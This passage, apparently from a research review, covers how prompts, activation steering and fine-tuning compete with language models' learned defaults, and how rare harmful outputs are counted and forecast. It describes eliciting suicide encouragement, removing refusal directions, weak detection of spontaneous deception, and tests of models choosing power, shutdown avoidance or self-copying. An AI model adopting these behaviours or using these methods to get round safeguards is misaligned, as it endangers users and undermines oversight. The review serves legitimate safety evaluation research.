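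Yu and colleagues used this method on 200 prompts, half of which Pythia-1.4b had answered with the learned capital. A head in layer 15, which they called the memory head, consistently favoured the learned capital. To test whether it affected the answer, they multiplied its value vectors by a number α. An α of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution, and −0.7 reverses and shrinks it. In the example, an α of −0.7 would make the head add −1.4 to the log odds instead of 2, ignoring any indirect effects through later layers.

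With an α of −0.7, the share of learned capitals across all the prompts fell from 43 to 4 per cent, and the share of false cities rose from 26 to 86 per cent. Strengthening the learned answer was harder. Scaling up the memory head raised the share of learned capitals only to 50 per cent, possibly because other parts of the network store much of the model's information about a country.

Reversing the memory head removed any visible effect of a country's frequency. Yu and colleagues conclude that the intervention overcame the frequency effect, but a low overall rate could also hide it. Suppose the model originally gave the learned capital for 20 per cent of prompts about rare countries and 60 per cent of prompts about common ones. If the intervention divided the odds by 20 in both cases, the rates would fall to about 1 and 7 per cent. The odds for common countries would still be six times those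 for rare ones, but the lines on a graph would look almost flat.

The memory head mainly promoted words related to geography. On CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, the same intervention produced fewer learned answers, fewer prompted answers, and more answers that were neither. The intervention therefore does not seem to be a general way to switch a model between answering from memory and answering from the prompt.

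### Where the two answers compete

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of facts. One of their prompts was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They gave GPT-2 small 10,000 such prompts, and it repeated the false word in 96 per cent of cases.

They then converted the residual stream into word scores after each layer, as if that layer were the last. The scores of both words rose through the network, and a clear gap opened only after the fifth layer. Self-attention contributed more to the gap than the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The correct word also ended with a high score, so, as with some of the cipher answers, the information was present in the model but missing from its output.

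Two heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70 per cent of the network's total effect against the false word. They gave most of their attention weight to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, but did not raise the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of correct answers fell from 4.1 to 0.7 per cent. When they instead multiplied the weight each head gave to the false word by five, the share rose to 50 per cent. Changing three such weights in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30 to 50 per cent.

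This is direct evidence that one part of a network can suppress an answer that other parts promote, but weaker evidence that common behaviours suppress rare ones. Ortu and colleagues note that earlier research had found that the same two heads reduce copying in GPT-2 small. The heads may therefore lower the score of any word the model is about to repeat, however well it has learned the alternative. If the competition account is right, the heads should lower the false word's score more when the true fact is more frequent, but the experiment did not compare facts by frequency.

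### What has held up in newer models

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work by Ortu and colleagues in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small ranked the correct word first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, so nearly half of the original tests had no clear learned answer for the false statement to contradict. Dotsinski and colleagues removed those prompts and still reproduced the main findings in both models.

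But the intervention generalised poorly. In GPT-2 small, it worked best on products whose names contain the maker's name, such as the Honda Aviator. Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of correct answers from 5 to 50 per cent, about as much as changing the two heads did, though the sets of prompts differed somewhat. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of correct answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.

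A head's role can also depend on how the prompt presents the false claim. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) identified the four heads in Gemma-2b that most affected the prompted answer when the claim was a single sentence. Two of the four had the opposite effect when the claim was presented in a coherent paragraph. Interventions could also cancel each other out. When the claim came in a paragraph, changing the three most useful components raised the probability of the learned answer from 3 to 24 per cent, but changing the top ten raised it only to 14 per cent.

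Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that a model has to recall the learned answer, read the answer in the prompt and choose between them. They trained Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 models to follow instructions to either ignore or rely on the prompt's claim. In each model, they found a single direction in one layer's activations that controlled the choice. Changing the activations along this direction, a form of activation steering, also controlled the choice in versions of the models without this training. If the choice is a separate step, an instruction could reverse the answer without weakening the learned fact, which fits the prompt-conditioned account.

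The broadest check on the frequency effect is *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which repeated the false-capital test on 31 models from four families and estimated each country's frequency from a general word list. Seventeen of the models were clearly more likely to give the learned capital when the country was more frequent. In every family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network, which supports the earlier finding that they compete late.

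Frequency had no effect in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models had enough training data to learn even rare facts firmly, or that the word list did not match their data. A simpler reason may be that, with this question format, the two models kept the learned capital in only 0.0 and 2.1 per cent of cases, which leaves almost nothing for frequency to affect. With an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" in place of the question, both kept it in about 95 per cent of cases.

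That change in wording had a far larger effect than frequency did in any of these experiments. Irrelevant text also had large effects. Placing a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's use of the false city from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one of the Ministral-3 models. The log-odds rule could not have predicted either change, because the passage is not evidence about Poland in any ordinary sense.

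### Confidence in the learned answer

Frequency in training text is an indirect measure of how strongly a model favours an answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured the model's confidence instead. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses and Olympic records, and gave six models documents with altered answers. When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31 per cent of the time.

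For the models that reported token probabilities, confidence was measured as the average probability of the tokens in the answer given without a document. The higher a model's confidence in its own answer, the less often it adopted the document's answer. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across the subjects, so a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 percentage points in that rate.

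The simplest log-odds rule would often predict a steeper fall in uptake than Wu and colleagues found. Suppose a model adopts the document's answer 80 per cent of the time when its confidence in its own answer is 50 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, the odds against its own answer are one-ninth as high. If the document carries the same evidence, uptake should drop to 31 per cent, a fall of 49 points. Their steepest slope gives a fall of 18 points. The comparison is rough, because average token probability is not the probability of the whole answer and the documents varied greatly in how believable they were.

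The believability of the document's answer had a separate effect on uptake. When asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but rejected 300 mg. Uptake was also lower when the prompt called for reasonable judgement than when it required strict use of the document, and it fell more steeply as the model's confidence in its own answer rose. A strict instruction thus hid part of the effect of the default, as the log-odds rule predicts for strong prompts.

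Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, looked at how much a model's answers to one question vary with the statement placed before it. They call this the question's susceptibility:

susceptibility = Σ p(c) × KL(answers given c ‖ average answers), summed over all statements c.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average is over all the statements. Suppose there are ten equally likely statements, each naming a different capital. The susceptibility is log 10, or 2.3, if the model always answers with the capital named in the statement, and zero if it always gives the learned answer.

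They tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact, using real and invented names. In Pythia-6.9b, real names had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The correlation between susceptibility and how often a name and its answer appeared together in training was only −0.23. Very familiar facts rarely had high susceptibility, but unfamiliar ones could have high or low susceptibility. Bhargava and colleagues found a similar pattern for single words.

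*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a prompt moves the model's original answers towards a chosen target. Susceptibility, by contrast, does not measure whether a statement moved the model towards the answer it named.

### Current assistants and explicit instructions

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The study used Wikipedia page views to separate obscure subjects from popular ones. The table shows how often each model adopted a false answer from the prompt. In the middle column, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. The last column comes from a smaller test on 100 questions of mixed popularity.

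| Model | False statement alone (obscure / popular) | After the model's own answer (obscure / popular) | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |

When the models saw only the false statement, a fact's popularity made little difference except in Llama, because nearly all the rates of adopting the false answer were close to 100 per cent. When the conversation also included the model's own earlier answer, every model except Gemini was clearly less likely to adopt false answers about popular facts. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views reduced the odds of adopting the false answer by 31 to 40 per cent (the result for Gemini was not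 robust). This would be expected if the model's earlier answer acts as evidence for that answer and lowers the odds of adopting the false one enough for differences in the default to become visible.

Popularity is only a proxy for the default. With no statement in the prompt, the models answered between 40 and 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so the answer that competed with the false statement was often wrong too. DeepSeek's rates in the middle column are low partly because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

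Explicit instructions had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the same false statement still in the prompt, three of them gave it in no more than 12 per cent of cases. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) similarly found that eight models followed document-only instructions 95 to 99 per cent of the time. Under the instruction to use their own knowledge, models again kept to what they had learned more often for popular facts than for obscure ones. So default strength affected the outcome, but an explicit instruction could override it almost completely.

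### From facts to tone, honesty and persona

To follow a false-capital prompt, the model only has to copy a word from it, but a request for a blunt tone does not contain the blunt reply. No single word decides whether a reply is blunt, so researchers also cannot subtract one word's score from another's to see whether the prompted or the default tone is more likely. The attention heads that Ortu and colleagues studied act on a word already in the prompt, and they may have nothing to act on when a prompt only describes a style.

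The yes-or-no persona questions that Bigelow and colleagues used are a closer match, because the model again chooses between two words and the in-context examples contain the word that the persona would choose. The log odds behaved similarly, with a stronger default requiring more examples. But a persona in free conversation has to persist over hundreds of words, and each sentence the model writes becomes part of the evidence it uses to write the next.

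The share of false capitals in a model's answers does not show whether the model is being honest. A model that answers "London" may still be able to recall the true capital, since the prompt could be a reading exercise in which London is the right answer. These experiments therefore partly measure how the model interprets an ambiguous request. A test of honesty needs to distinguish answering within a stated fiction from misleading a user who wants the truth, and the share of false capitals is the same for both.

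The influential heads differed even between facts about geography and facts about consumer products, so there is little reason to expect the same heads to control tone. The direction that Minder and colleagues found is a better candidate for controlling tone, because it concerns whether an answer comes from the prompt or from training, not the answer's subject. But like the heads, it was found using prompts that state the competing answer.

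The evidence suggests that personas may work differently from facts in the prompt. When a model repeats a false capital from the prompt, the capital it learned in training can keep a high score to the end, but the false one scores higher. The evil persona that Gilg and colleagues studied seemed to replace the Assistant's preferences rather than outweigh them.

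## Rare responses counted in a billion samples

Most of the experiments so far dealt with fairly common behaviours or estimated rarity indirectly, for example from word counts in web text. For their benchmark, PosteriorBench, Xun and colleagues counted rare behaviours directly in a billion replies from a small language model. They then tried to make the same behaviours common with instructions, selected prompts, activation steering and fine-tuning.

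### Fifty million replies to each prompt

The researchers drew 20 short English prompts at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One asked for a review of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and another asked who the mascot of the Tokyo Skytree is. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, answered each prompt 50 million times at a temperature of 1, writing at most 50 tokens per reply.

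A program then searched every reply for seven features: an em dash, a Chinese character, a mention of ChatGPT, a particular swear word, a mention of goblins, a phrase of the form "it's not X, it's Y", and a word repeated at least three times in a row. These are simple stand-ins for real unwanted behaviours, such as rudeness or switching languages. According to *Rare LLM behaviours*, an online list of known oddities, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 models did develop a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors.

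Each of the 140 pairings of a prompt with a feature has its own default frequency. In 108 of them, the feature appeared in at least 500 replies, which keeps the standard error below 5 per cent of the estimated frequency. For each feature, Xun and colleagues chose the rarest, the median and the most common of these 108 pairings, giving 21 tasks. Their frequencies ranged from 1 in 100,000, for mentions of ChatGPT in a story about a wrestling match, to 1 in 10, for Chinese characters in answers about the Tokyo mascot.

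### Raising a rare behaviour to 10 per cent

A method passed a task if at least 10 per cent of the replies it produced showed the feature. The frequency therefore had to rise by a factor of at least

10% / default frequency.

That is a tenfold increase for a feature that starts at 1 in 100 and a 10,000-fold increase for one that starts at 1 in 100,000. Rarer tasks are harder by definition on this measure, so the useful test is whether the same kind of prompt falls further short on them. The log-odds rule predicts that it will if the prompt provides equal evidence for every feature.

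The simplest method was a direct instruction, one fixed sentence per feature, such as a request to mention goblins in the first sentence of the reply. For prompt selection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 1,024 candidate system prompts for each task. Qwen answered 16 times under each, and the researchers used several scoring rules to pick one. For activation steering, they chose the layer and strength separately for each task. The table gives the share of replies with the feature on five of the 21 tasks. The selected prompt in the table is the one chosen for its success rate.

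| Feature and request | Default frequency | Direct instruction | Selected prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash, book review | 2.5% | 11% | 99% | 19% |
| Goblins, book review | 0.011% | 11% | 99% | 2% |
| Swear word, meaning of an idiom | 0.0056% | 17% | 92% | 20% |
| ChatGPT, social networking tools | 0.0051% | 70% | 93% | 0% |
| Swear word, empathy for game characters | 0.0018% | 11% | 98% | 19% |

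The direct instruction raised both em dashes and swearing about game characters to 11 per cent, although the swearing was about 1,400 times rarer by default. It multiplied the odds of em dashes by about 5 and the odds of swearing by about 7,000. The ChatGPT feature was also among the rarest, and the instruction worked best on it. Default frequency would have been a poor guide to these results, as the prompt-conditioned account predicts.

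The two swearing tasks are a closer comparison, because they used the same instruction and differed only in the user's question. By default, the swear word was about three times rarer in responses to the question about game characters, and the instruction produced it less often there (11 per cent compared with 17). The competition account predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is small and comes from a single pair of questions.

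Changing the wording had a much larger effect. On the book review, the successful system prompt told the model to put em dashes around its section headings, which raised the rate from 11 to 99 per cent, so the model could produce the character despite the low rate under the direct instruction. Selected prompts exceeded 90 per cent on all five tasks, and these rates are too close to 100 per cent to show much about the effect of rarity. The number of candidates needed to find a working prompt would be a better measure of difficulty. Testing all 1,024 candidates took about 16,000 replies, whereas the swear word appears on average once in about 56,000 ordinary answers about game characters.

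### When rarity predicted failure

Rarity strongly affected fine-tuning. The simplest method collected genuine examples of the feature from the original model's replies and trained the model on them. Five methods from earlier research were more elaborate and used replies generated during training by the current model or an earlier version of it. With a budget of about 500,000 generated or scored replies, these five methods failed only on tasks with default frequencies below 1 in 100, and most failures were on tasks below 1 in 10,000.

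The methods learn from examples they happen to draw, and half a million ordinary replies contain only about five examples of a feature that appears in 1 in 100,000. Xun and colleagues also tried lowering the pass mark to 1 per cent, but few of the failed runs then passed. Most of the models that still failed never showed the feature in 1,024 replies. This link between rarity and difficulty arises because rare examples take more samples to find, and it would exist even if prompts worked equally well on rare and common behaviours.

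Plain fine-tuning did better than the elaborate methods, but it needed about a million replies before its output resembled the genuine rare replies as closely as the output of less resource-intensive methods did.

Steering failed in a different pattern. Across the 108 pairings, it always passed on em dashes, Chinese characters, swearing and repeated words, and always failed on ChatGPT, goblins and the "it's not X, it's Y" phrase. Frequencies in both groups ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 100. For example, steering passed on swearing about game characters but failed on "it's not X, it's Y" in advice about succeeding in life, even though the phrase was over 300 times more common than the swearing.

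The explanation is unclear. Swearing and mentioning goblins can each take a single word, so the length of the target does not explain the difference. Perhaps one direction in the activations can represent a rude tone or a change of language more easily than a particular topic. Ranking the behaviours by default frequency would not have predicted which ones steering could produce.

### An instruction that failed on a more common behaviour

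Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that need judgement to recognise: sincerely encouraging the user to commit suicide, and claiming to have a human body. Both come from the catalogue in *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026). The prompt was an ordinary question about how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. Two other language models judged complete replies of up to 2,048 tokens, and a reply counted only if both judged that it showed the behaviour.

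In 3.4 million replies, the model encouraged suicide about 2 times in 10,000 and claimed to have a body about 9 times in 10,000. Both behaviours were more common than many of the simple features, but every method reproduced them less faithfully than it reproduced the simple features on average. For encouraging suicide, the direct instruction fell below 10 per cent in every run, although the same kind of instruction had passed for swearing about game characters, which was about 13 times rarer.

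The evidence is weaker for claims of having a body. No method fell below 10 per cent there, and the poor scores for this behaviour came from a measure of how closely the replies resembled genuine ones, which tends to give worse scores to longer text. So only one of the two behaviours was clearly hard to elicit by asking for it.

The most plausible explanation for the failure is that training has taught the model to refuse this request. The model had written more than 700 such replies without being asked, so a lack of ability can't easily explain the failure. Neither can rarity, given the result for swearing.

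### Refusal as a separate obstacle

A language model usually refuses because of the request. A question about how to excel in life gives it no reason to refuse, so a harmful sentence can appear in the answer on rare occasions. An instruction to encourage suicide makes a harmful reply more relevant, but also makes a refusal more likely.

As a made-up example, suppose an instruction multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 10,000. That would raise a default frequency of 2.24 in 10,000 to 69 per cent. If the instruction also sets off a refusal in 95 per cent of replies, the behaviour can occur only in the other 5 per cent, so its final rate is about 3.5 per cent. A clearer instruction could not raise this above 5 per cent unless it also reduced refusals. The default frequency stays the same because the ordinary question does not set off the refusal.

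WeirdChat shows that harmful replies can be common on some prompts even when the user didn't ask for them. Chowdhury and colleagues used automated searches to find over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open-weight models. Some patterns appeared in about 1 per cent of replies and others in nearly all of them. In one case, a user described a family's medical costs and asked how to help, and the model encouraged suicide.

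Research on model activations supports treating refusal as its own mechanism. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found a direction associated with refusing by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. The direction still helped predict when models would refuse to engage with people who wrote about suicidal thoughts, and removing it from the activations of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B made refusals less common. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge also share much of this direction.

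Users in Goel and colleagues' study were disclosing distress, not requesting harmful text, so the study does not directly explain the failed instruction. Suppressing refusal made the models engage more with distressed users, but it did not reliably make the replies less risky and sometimes made them riskier. Guidance written by clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies.

gpt-oss-120b also refused when Xun and colleagues asked it to write the material for a steering vector that encourages suicide, so they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model tested in *BLOOM-WILT*, refused to encourage self-harm even when prompted to.

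Refusal has only been inferred as the cause of the failure in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Some of the successful instructions on simple features reached only 11 per cent, so a failure at 10 per cent may not reflect a large difference. The instruction may also have failed because it asked a weak model to combine useful advice with a statement that contradicts it. Researchers could test the refusal explanation by removing the model's refusal direction and repeating the instruction. A large rise in the success rate would support it, especially if the behaviour stayed equally rare on the ordinary question.

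### Comparing the replies, not just their number

A prompt can make goblins appear in every reply and still produce a different kind of reply from the ones in which the model mentions goblins by itself. Xun and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Let p be the distribution of the original model's replies that show the feature, and q the distribution of the prompted replies that show it. Then

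forward KL = Σ p(reply) × log(p(reply)/q(reply)),

reverse KL = Σ q(reply) × log(q(reply)/p(reply)).

Forward and reverse KL are both zero if the two distributions are identical. Forward KL is large when the prompted replies leave out kinds of reply that occur by default. Reverse KL is large when the prompt often produces replies that would be very unusual even among the model's rare default replies.

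Suppose goblin replies come in three kinds, and each of two prompts makes goblins appear in every reply. The numbers below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Kind of reply | Without a prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a goblin in passing | 60% | 98% | 30% |
| Confuses the book with a fantasy novel | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| Repeats the word "goblin" | 1% | 1% | 50% |
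| Forward KL | | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.44 | 1.61 |

Prompt A almost never produces the second kind, which raises its forward KL. Prompt B covers both common kinds reasonably well, but half of its replies repeat the word. The model hardly ever does this by default, so Prompt B's reverse KL is higher. A tester who counted only mentions of goblins would give both prompts a perfect score.

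The measured divergences were much larger. On the idiom task, the prompt that scored best on a measure favouring natural replies still had forward and reverse KLs of about 25 each. A reverse KL of 25 means that a typical prompted reply is about 70 billion times more probable under the prompt than among the model's own swearing replies. Small differences can produce a ratio this large because they multiply along the text. Over 50 tokens, an average factor of about 1.6 per token is enough.

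Fine-tuning on real examples did far better on this task, with a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3, but it used 3.7 million replies. Steering had passed the 10 per cent mark, but its forward and reverse KLs were about 50 and 47, and its replies were mostly gibberish.

### Prompted and spontaneous instances

The printed replies illustrate these divergences. In a sample answer about social networking tools, the original model listed ChatGPT among tools that use artificial intelligence. Under two of the more natural prompting methods, the model instead introduced itself as ChatGPT. In the two swearing tasks, the original model's sample replies used the swear word in a quotation or an explanation, while several prompted replies swore at the user.

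The most successful prompts were also less faithful. On the five tasks in the first table, prompts chosen only for success rate had reverse KLs of 28 to 36, while those chosen by the score that favours natural replies had reverse KLs of 9 to 25 but mostly succeeded less often. Switching to the original model after the first few words, or mixing its predictions with the prompted ones, lowered both divergences on average. This suggests that the prompts often steer the model too strongly towards the feature.

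This makes it harder to relate default frequency to difficulty, because the result depends on how broadly the researcher defines the behaviour. If goblins appear in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary replies, and 1 per cent of those replies merely repeat the word, the default frequency of repetition is one in a million. Half of the replies under Prompt B merely repeat the word, so the prompt has made the one-in-a-million behaviour common, but the tester has recorded a success for the more frequent behaviour of mentioning goblins at all.

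Unfaithful samples also give poor estimates of rarity. In principle, one can estimate a behaviour's default frequency by prompting for it and weighting each successful reply by its original probability divided by its prompted probability. The average weight, counting unsuccessful replies as zero, is the estimate. But the number of replies needed is roughly e raised to the forward KL, divided by the success rate. For the natural-scoring prompt on the idiom task, that is hundreds of billions, whereas ordinary sampling produces the swear word about once in 18,000 replies. With 960 replies per task, estimates from selected prompts and mixtures of prompts were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90.

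Prompted and spontaneous behaviour can also differ in a model's activations. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct some scenarios with an instruction to deceive and others with only an incentive, then computed the activation direction that separated deceptive from honest replies in each setting. The cosine between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and unrelated ones would average about 0.01, so instructed and spontaneous deception partly shared a representation.

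A classifier trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but one trained on instructed deception was less good at detecting the spontaneous kind. When the task was to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, a classifier trained on instructed examples identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications, while one trained on spontaneous examples identified over 90 per cent. Steering transferred in both directions, and instructed examples generally gave more effective vectors. Prompted examples may therefore be useful for changing a behaviour but poor for training a classifier to detect its spontaneous form.

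*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Its lie detectors separated truthful replies from instructed deception with scores of 0.90 to 1.00, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the models deceived without being told to, the scores were only 0.53 to 0.72.

### A small model and short replies

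The frequencies in PosteriorBench are unusually exact, but they come from one small model. Qwen reports that this model scores 52.1 without written-out reasoning on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, compared with 61.2 for the version with 2 billion weights. Some of the weak results for direct instructions may therefore reflect the model's limited ability to follow instructions. A stronger model might use an em dash nearly every time when told to, regardless of how often it does so by default.

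The counts also depend on the sampling settings. Xun and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary, while Qwen recommends that the 2-billion-weight version be limited to the 20 most likely tokens at each step, with a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. Settings like these could remove many strange replies and make repeated words much rarer. Replies to the simple tasks were also cut off at 50 tokens, so the counts miss any goblin that would have appeared later.

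The checks on larger models covered only four tasks, two on Qwen3.8-27B and two on Gemma-4-31B-it, all using the question about excelling in life. They tested prompts and steering but not fine-tuning. The replies again differed greatly from the genuine rare ones. Chinese characters appeared by default in 0.9 per cent of the small model's replies, 0.3 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's and 0.009 per cent of Gemma's. The reverse KL of a direct instruction was 24, 28 and 88 respectively, so the instructed replies were least natural in the model where the feature was rarest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Gemma differs from the other two in many other ways.

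## How a behaviour's frequency varies from prompt to prompt

Most tests send a model many prompts and report a single average, but behaviours with the same average can differ greatly in how much their frequency varies from prompt to prompt. Xun and colleagues counted each feature separately on every prompt.

Suppose an assistant has two odd behaviours, and each appears in 1 of every 10,000 replies to ordinary requests. It calls the user by the wrong name with the same 1-in-10,000 chance on every request. It answers in Russian nearly every time on one request in 10,000, and never on the rest.

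| | Wrong name | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing it in one reply to each of 10,000 requests | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of seeing it in 100 replies to each of 1,000 requests | over 99.9% | 10% |
| Highest rate on any request | 1 in 10,000 | nearly 100% |

A tester who sends each request once cannot tell the two habits apart. But a user who knows a request that triggers the Russian habit can reliably get a Russian reply without asking for Russian. No ordinary request reliably produces the wrong name, so a prompt would have to multiply the odds of that habit by about 10,000 to give it a 50% chance. The default frequency cannot predict this difference because it is the same for both habits.

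A behaviour's average frequency limits the share of requests that can often produce it. If a behaviour averages 1 in 10,000, at most 1 request in 5,000 can produce it half the time or more, because otherwise those requests alone would push the average higher. If it averages 1 in a million, the limit is 1 request in 500,000. Someone who picks requests at random therefore has to search longer for a rarer behaviour, but this doesn't apply to someone who chooses them deliberately.

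### Forecasting the highest rates from a small test

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before release, but users then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the small test to forecast how likely the worst of the later queries are to produce a given behaviour. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the behaviour the query's elicitation probability. The average of this probability over ordinary queries is the behaviour's default frequency.

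They first measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

(The logarithms are natural.) The score rises with p. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million and 0.37 for 50 per cent. They then take the ten highest scores, note what share of the queries scored at least that high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share:

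log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which they convert back to a probability:

ψ<sub>n</sub> = −(log n + b)/a, and p<sub>n</sub> = exp(−exp(−ψ<sub>n</sub>)).

(The paper prints the first formula with the opposite sign in front of b, which does not follow from the line before it.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line for the largest values. Jones and colleagues assume their scores are of this type. They justify this partly by analogy with the way a model's error falls during training, so the main evidence for it is how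 well the forecasts turn out.

According to the formula, −log p<sub>n</sub> shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then halves the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach about 3 per cent, and one in 100,000 about 18 per cent, even though the best query in a test of 1,000 would produce the behaviour only about once in 1,000 replies.

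The average over those 1,000 test queries would be about 1 in 750,000, and a single query would account for three-quarters of it. If the line holds, the average over all queries is about 1 in 67,000, eleven times as high, because most of it comes from queries too rare to appear in the test. So a small test can badly underestimate the default frequency itself. The ten highest values also show how fast the probabilities are climbing, which an average doesn't show.

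### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances in most of their experiments. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries about each substance. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. To avoid sampling millions of replies, they mostly computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it.

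They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries and extrapolates from it. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The last row comes from a separate experiment on system prompts.

| What they forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
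|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so many of the individual forecasts were poor. Forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

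The baseline's larger errors suggest that typical queries don't predict extreme ones well, though a better curve fitted to all the queries might also have been accurate. The two methods were about equally accurate when they used only 100 test queries to forecast for 10,000. The ten highest scores are then a tenth of the test queries, so some of them may not be extreme.

The experiment on system prompts is closer to ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The system prompts contained no request for such answers. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with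 12 for the baseline. But when the researchers combined the results for ten questions at a time, the two methods were about equally accurate.

A smaller experiment sampled between 100 and 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. It correctly forecast whether any query would have more than a 50 per cent chance of producing the key word in 75 per cent of cases. Sampling this many replies takes a lot of compute. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a way to use fewer replies to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviours.

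The forecasts also depend on the source of the queries. In one of the paper's examples, the highest elicitation probability rose faster with the number of queries when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them than when Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Jones and colleagues always drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real users may start asking about new things after a model's release, and attackers adapt their queries to the model. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, far less than the increase from a test to billions of queries.

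### When the mix of prompts changes

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already given a formal statement of the problem. They want to estimate

Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a distribution D,

where M is the model, D is a fully specified distribution of inputs and C equals 1 when the output shows the behaviour. They used a temperature of zero, so each input produces the behaviour either always or never, as with the Russian replies.

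Wu and Hilton used tiny models, with one, two or four layers, and the behaviour they studied was outputting a particular token. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as strings of English words or of pieces of Python code. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and found tokens with true frequencies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then tried to estimate these frequencies from only 65,536 runs, in which such a token would usually not appear.

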